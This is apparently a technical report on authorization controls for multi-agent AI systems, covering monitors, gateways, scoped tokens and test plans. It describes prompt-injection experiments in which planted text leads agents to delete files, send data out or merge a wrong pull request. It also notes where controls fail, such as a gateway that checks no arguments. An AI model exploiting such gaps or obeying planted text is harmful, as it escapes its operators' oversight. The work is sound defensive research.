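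- True alerts: 5 × 0.99 ≈ 5
- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about one alert in 21 is real. At ten minutes each, checking all 105 takes 17.5 hours, more than two people can do in a working day. After a week of this, the staff will probably start closing alerts unread. Catching the last 1% of bad hand-offs would hardly change the workload, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave ten false alerts a day, and one in three of all alerts would be real.

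SEAgent produced two false positives in a benchmark of 214 tasks, a rate of about 1%. That is low for a research system, but if the rate held for every hand-off, this company would get the 100 false alerts.

The excess-grant and late-use alerts should do much better because they compare exact records. They go wrong only when a record or role list is wrong, and correcting it prevents the same mistake from recurring. Detectors that flag unusual behavior are better reserved for hand-offs that lead to a change. If 1,000 of the 10,000 hand-offs carry permission to write, and all 5 bad ones are among them, the same detector raises about 10 false alerts.

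### When to block a call

At 3,000 calls an hour, an agent makes 500 in the ten minutes it may take someone to open an alert. Reporting alone is therefore adequate only if the company can undo what the agent does in the meantime. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access stops future reads but can't take back information already delivered, and that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. The monitor should block merges, deletions, payments and messages to outsiders until it has finished checking them.

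It should also block any violation of an exact rule, even when the request is a harmless read. The classifier has no legitimate use for a scope outside its role, so refusing one does no harm if the role list is right. An increase in an agent's reach should be reported rather than blocked, since it shows what could happen and the remedy is usually to redesign the workflow.

Many cases fall in between, and the right setting depends on how often the rule is wrong. Muruaga's gateway can deny a call that falls outside the stated intent, allow it with a warning, or mark it in the log. The owner can start with warnings and switch to denial once the intent records are reliable. Muruaga recommends enforcing prohibited combinations from the first day, because that check doesn't depend on interpreting the user's request.

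The gateway also refuses every action while it can't reach the log. This prevents an attacker from disabling the log and then working unobserved, but it also means a storage failure stops all the agents. That interruption seems justified for merges, though the owner might reasonably let the classifier keep querying a public vulnerability database during an outage.

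## Test whether the controls stop misuse, and what they cost

A log with no violations may mean that the controls work, or only that no agent has tried anything forbidden. A useful test therefore records separately whether the model chose a forbidden action and whether the server carried it out. For example, planted text might lead the classifier to request a merge. The model has then failed, but the repository stays unchanged if GitHub refuses the request. If the classifier ignores the planted text, the repository also stays unchanged, but the test hasn't shown whether GitHub would have refused the merge.

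Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, calls the first event compromise and the second harmful execution. For a request *q*, a task *t* and an authorization policy *p*:

C(*q*, *t*) = 1 if *q* is outside the authority for *t*, otherwise 0

H(*q*, *p*, *t*) = 1 if C(*q*, *t*) = 1 and the server executes *q* under *p*, otherwise 0

The policy appears only in the second definition. A narrower token can reduce harmful execution, but it doesn't make the model less likely to choose the wrong action.

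### One request under four policies

Language models vary from run to run, which makes policies hard to compare. An agent might try to delete a file when it has a broad token and merely read it when it has a narrow one, and the narrow token would get credit for the difference. Hagverdiyev avoids this with a method called paired replay:

1. The model gets an ordinary task, such as summarizing `report.txt`, and fetches the file.
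2. The fetched text contains a planted instruction, such as an order to delete the file.
3. The model chooses its next request, and the software freezes the action, resource and arguments.
4. The software submits that same request under each of four policies, resetting the environment each time.
5. If a policy denies the request, the model gets one more turn.

The first policy used a bearer token with no limits on actions or resources. The second used a token that listed the permitted actions and resources. The third added DPoP to those limits, and the fourth had a separate policy engine, Open Policy Agent (OPA), enforce them.

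The 128 scenarios covered files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each ran every scenario ten times.

| Model | Valid decisions | Forbidden requests | Executed with the broad token | Executed under any scoped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
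| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

Gemma made forbidden requests more often than Llama 3.1 but did slightly less harm, because more of its requests failed for reasons unrelated to the token's scope. In one published trace, the request was for a calendar that didn't exist. Of the 2,054 forbidden requests in total, 405 failed even with the broad token, so those failures can't be attributed to the scoped policies.

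Hagverdiyev acknowledges that the zeros are expected from a server that compares each request with a list. DPoP showed no added benefit because the rightful client always presented its own token, so there were no stolen tokens to reject. OPA showed none because it applied the same limits as the scoped token. In a separate set of eight checks, DPoP worked correctly, including against a stolen token presented without its key.

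The scoped policies also blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests that the models made after reading the planted text. But a researcher had written the permissions by hand for each task, knowing what it required. A company would have to infer them from the user's request or from an agent's role. The experiment had no delegation chain, so it doesn't show whether permissions stay narrow as agents hand work to one another.

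Hagverdiyev also tested two hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. In 487 valid decisions after reading planted text, neither chose a forbidden action. The server never had to refuse one, so the result is not evidence about the policies. A company that tests only with a strong model may also see no forbidden actions, even if its server would have allowed them.

### Insert the forbidden call directly

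Muruaga avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call, and the gateway has to handle it.

The full evaluation has 3,154 instances, but that total combines several kinds of test, and some instances overlap. The inserted calls account for 609 of the 3,154, and each pairs a user's task with an attack from AgentDojo.

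| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding a calendar event | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The ban on dangerous combinations accounts for most of the fall in successful attacks of the first type, and intent binding accounts for the fall in the other two. The success rates without the gateway are below 100% because some attacks need an earlier step that hadn't happened. One attack, which tried to remove a user from Slack, never succeeded even without the gateway, so its failure with the gateway isn't evidence that the gateway blocked it. Testers therefore need to run every attack with the control off first to check that it can succeed.

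Eighteen attacks got through. In four, the agent deleted a file after reading one, a combination missing from the list of prohibited pairs. An administrator could fix that by adding the pair. In the other 14, the attacker's call was the same kind of action that the user's task required, such as writing to a calendar. The gateway doesn't check arguments, so it couldn't distinguish the attacker's calendar event from the user's.

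Muruaga doesn't consider either problem a core limitation. The second seems more serious than that, because it would also let the patcher install a malicious version of a library.

In all 99 tests of delegation chains, the gateway made the intended decision, allowing 23 and refusing 76. It refused attempts to widen a scope, exceed a budget, use expired authority or act while the log was unavailable. These tests show that the code follows its own rules, but not how much legitimate work agents in a chain would still complete.

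#### The cost in completed tasks

Muruaga measured lost work separately, using a live model and 949 pairs of tasks and attacks. In the strict setting, the gateway blocked every action that needed a person's approval. In the interactive setting, the software simulated that approval if the action met every other requirement.

| Tasks | Completed without the gateway | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
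| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, task completion fell from about 84% by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. Of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded, roughly one in six failed in the strict setting and one in ten in the interactive one. Progent, another system that restricts agents' tools, reduced completion by a similar amount on the banking and office tasks.

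A new deployment might lose more. Muruaga corrected software faults and unworkable rules before the final runs, and simulated approval involves no waiting.

### Who should do the narrowing

Tests by Xu and colleagues suggest that a control's drawbacks depend heavily on who narrows the authority. They compared two defenses against actions that the user had reserved for approval, using the same 600 office tasks. In the first, a separate agent turned the user's original request into a policy, and software checked every call against it, regardless of what the agents had told one another. In the second, the policy was passed along with the work, and each delegating agent could narrow it but not widen it.

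| | Policy from the original request | Policy narrowed by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions carried out | Fewer, but not zero | None |
| Needed calls blocked, worst case | 3.5% | 54.5% |
| Effect on completed tasks | At most 4.5 points | A loss of up to 36.3 points |
| Extra text for the models to process | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

Agents took fewer reserved actions under the second defense than under the first, in fact none, but largely because it kept them from doing their work. The delegating agents couldn't foresee what later agents would need, so they cut too much access. The first defense lowered completion by only 1.6 points on average.

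Every policy in the second group obeyed the rule that a child can't have more authority than its parent, so a system can follow that rule and still be nearly useless. In the patching system, a gateway or authorization server should therefore calculate the scopes from the role lists, rather than the supervisor's model choosing them for each job. The tests included no attacker, so the results are mainly evidence about lost work and unintentional mistakes.

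They also recorded whether the user's restriction reached the agent that acted. Teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the restriction in 44.7% of tasks but rarely took a reserved action. The mixed teams described earlier, in which Sol led weaker agents, took far more reserved actions. A team that passes its tests because its models rarely take such actions may fail after someone replaces the workers with a cheaper model.

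### Tests closer to a real deployment

No experiment described here combines a production authorization server, several agents running live models, and a count of the legitimate work lost, though some newer tests cover part of this combination.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a small broker that issues a narrower token at each hand-off and ties it to the receiving agent. They simulated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions if it had inherited a broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

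The ratio between the two numbers means little because the first is just the size of the environment the researchers built. The more useful finding is that the second number depends on the task and doesn't grow with the environment. One attack worked even with the broker, because an attacker who could impersonate the victim agent could also use its stolen token. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

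*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that checks whether a remote tool is still running the software that the company approved. The complete system blocked every attack tested and allowed every legitimate task, and it raised the 95th-percentile delay for normal calls by 25.7% compared with OAuth alone. The researchers connected the prototype to Keycloak, an open-source authorization server, but the main experiments simulated OAuth, and none involved one agent delegating to another.

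Simulations can miss faults in the actual server. *IceCube Takes Flight with Pelican* (2026) reports one such fault from the IceCube neutrino observatory, where the data-transfer team extended Keycloak to issue scopes for particular transfers. The extension seemed to work in initial tests, but the team then discovered that Keycloak allowed each user only one such scope across all active sessions. When one session requested a new scope, it replaced the old one, and existing refresh tokens produced access tokens with the new scope at the next refresh.

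The team stopped using Keycloak to issue tokens for Pelican. If the patching system had a similar fault, the patcher's request for `repo:write` could add that scope to the classifier's next token, even if neither agent misbehaved.

### A test plan for the patching system

The tester should use the same authorization server and gateway as the live system, with a copy of the repository and fake secrets. The three workers and five scopes make 15 combinations, few enough to test them all. The server should grant the seven that the workers need and refuse the other eight.

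If an agent requests more scopes than it is allowed, the server may issue a token with fewer scopes instead of returning an error. The server also passes the test in that case, so the tester has to check the scopes in the token.

The next tests cover each way that scopes can spread.

| Path | What the tester does | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor passes on its own token | Blocks the request for the classifier's narrow token, then starts a job | The supervisor stops. If it sends its own token anyway, the gateway rejects it because the classifier lacks the matching key |
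| Agents share credentials | Has the classifier request `repo:write` under the patcher's name | The authorization server refuses because the classifier can't sign with the patcher's key |
| The session collects scopes | Finishes a merge, then has the planner attempt another in the same session | GitHub refuses because the planner's token can only read |
| A token outlasts its task | Cancels the job, then uses the patcher's unexpired token | The gateway refuses because the task is closed |
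| A weak agent gets a stronger one to act | Plants text claiming that pull request 41 is the fix | The gateway refuses to let the patcher merge 41 because the task record names 14 |

The fourth test may have a different result if the tester bypasses the gateway. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (2026) notes that an API verifying JWTs locally won't detect a revocation before the token expires. The patcher's token might therefore keep working. If that is unacceptable, the company has to make the gateway the only route to the API or use an API that checks each token's status with the authorization server.

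Each test that expects a refusal also needs a matching call that should succeed, because otherwise a server that refuses everything would pass. One of the test conditions in *AuthorityLens* (2026) requires that a revoked refresh token produce no new access token while a separate grant keeps working. In the patching system, the tester could cancel a job and confirm that the nightly audit can still use the classifier. To look for a fault like the one in Keycloak, the tester could run two jobs at once, add a scope to one, and refresh the other's token.

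The fifth test needs two versions. In the first, the tester inserts the request to merge pull request 41 and checks whether the gateway refuses it. In the second, the agents read the planted text and decide what to do, which shows how often an attack leads to that request.

An agent can also get information through another agent that has more access. *EAIR* (2026) tests this with an assistant that can access only a public directory and has to ask a specialist that can read full records. The request is never for private data, but four fields in every record each contain a unique marker. If a marker turns up in the answer, the specialist has disclosed something it shouldn't have. The tester could put a fake password in the repository in the same way and search for it in the classifier's messages and in public comments.

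### What to measure

#### Excess scopes

The earlier count of eight excess agent-scope pairs describes a single moment. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, add up the excess over a whole job:

CSE = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> |A<sub>*t*</sub> \ P<sub>*t*</sub>|.

CSE stands for capability-step exposure. A<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of permissions available at step *t*, and P<sub>*t*</sub> is the set that the step needs. Take a simplified patching session with four steps (read, write, open a pull request, merge) that need one scope each:

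| How the session gets its scopes | Excess at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All four at the start | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |
| Step-up, keeping the old scopes | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| One at a time, each expiring after its step | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues also tested a live model on one simulated email task. After the model sent an approved message, it received planted text with instructions to send another. The second message went out in all nine runs where permissions persisted and in none of the three where they expired after each step. The software started with a record of exactly which permission each step required, so this was close to a best case.

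The tester should write down the needed scopes before starting, because there may be more than one reasonable list. Two testers using different lists could count different numbers of excess scopes in the same tokens. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's API for its cloud services, have no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of Google's tasks.

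#### Forbidden calls executed

For each forbidden call, the tester should record whether the control refused it, referred it to a person, allowed it, or was never applied because the call failed for another reason. The tester should count referrals separately, including all of PAuth's "blocked" calls, because a tired user may approve them.

#### Legitimate calls refused

The tester should run ordinary jobs with the controls on and off, and count finished jobs as well as refused calls, because an agent may recover from a refusal. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, models continued safely after between 54% (Mistral) and 100% (Qwen) of refusals, though the test didn't check whether they then finished the task. If the patching system handled 40 pushes a day and its completion rate fell as much as in Muruaga's interactive setting, three or four more jobs would fail each day.

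#### Delay

The checks are fast. Muruaga's gateway took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 at the 99th percentile on an otherwise idle laptop. In Donno and colleagues' reimbursement system, the signed requests and authority records took a median of 5.11 milliseconds. In Hagverdiyev's test, calls through OPA took 14 to 24 milliseconds, compared with about 2 for the broad token. The DPoP server rejected forbidden requests before verifying a signature, which is the only reason DPoP appeared faster than the broad token.

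These figures leave out network delays between separate machines. The patching system needs four token exchanges per job, two for the planner and one each for the classifier and patcher. At 50 milliseconds each, the exchanges would add 0.2 seconds. A ten-minute wait for the owner's approval would add 3,000 times as much. The tester should therefore time the whole job, from push to merge, and report the median and the 95th percentile.

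### How many trials a zero result needs

If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

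One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The tester would then need to find the cause, fix it and start again with new trials.

The formula is easy to misuse, because repeated runs of the same case aren't independent. Hagverdiyev's models made 6,374 valid decisions, but across only 128 scenarios. Counting scenarios would put the bound at about 2.3%, compared with 0.05% if every decision counted, and even the higher figure applies only to similar scenarios. Donno and colleagues ran five attacks 100 times each and rejected all 500 attempts. They note that these repetitions show how the software handles those five attacks, not how likely it is to catch others.

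For exact rules, such as which agent may hold which scope, testing all 15 combinations once is more useful than repeating one 300 times. The 300 trials are more useful for testing planted text, with variations in the wording, the file and the false claim.

A trial tests whether the server refuses forbidden calls only if such a call reaches the server. Qwen chose a forbidden action 8.9% of the time. At that rate, a model would need about 3,400 runs to produce 300 forbidden calls, while inserting the calls directly takes 300 runs.

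A 1% bound may still be too high for merges. If the true failure rate were 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chance may be higher.
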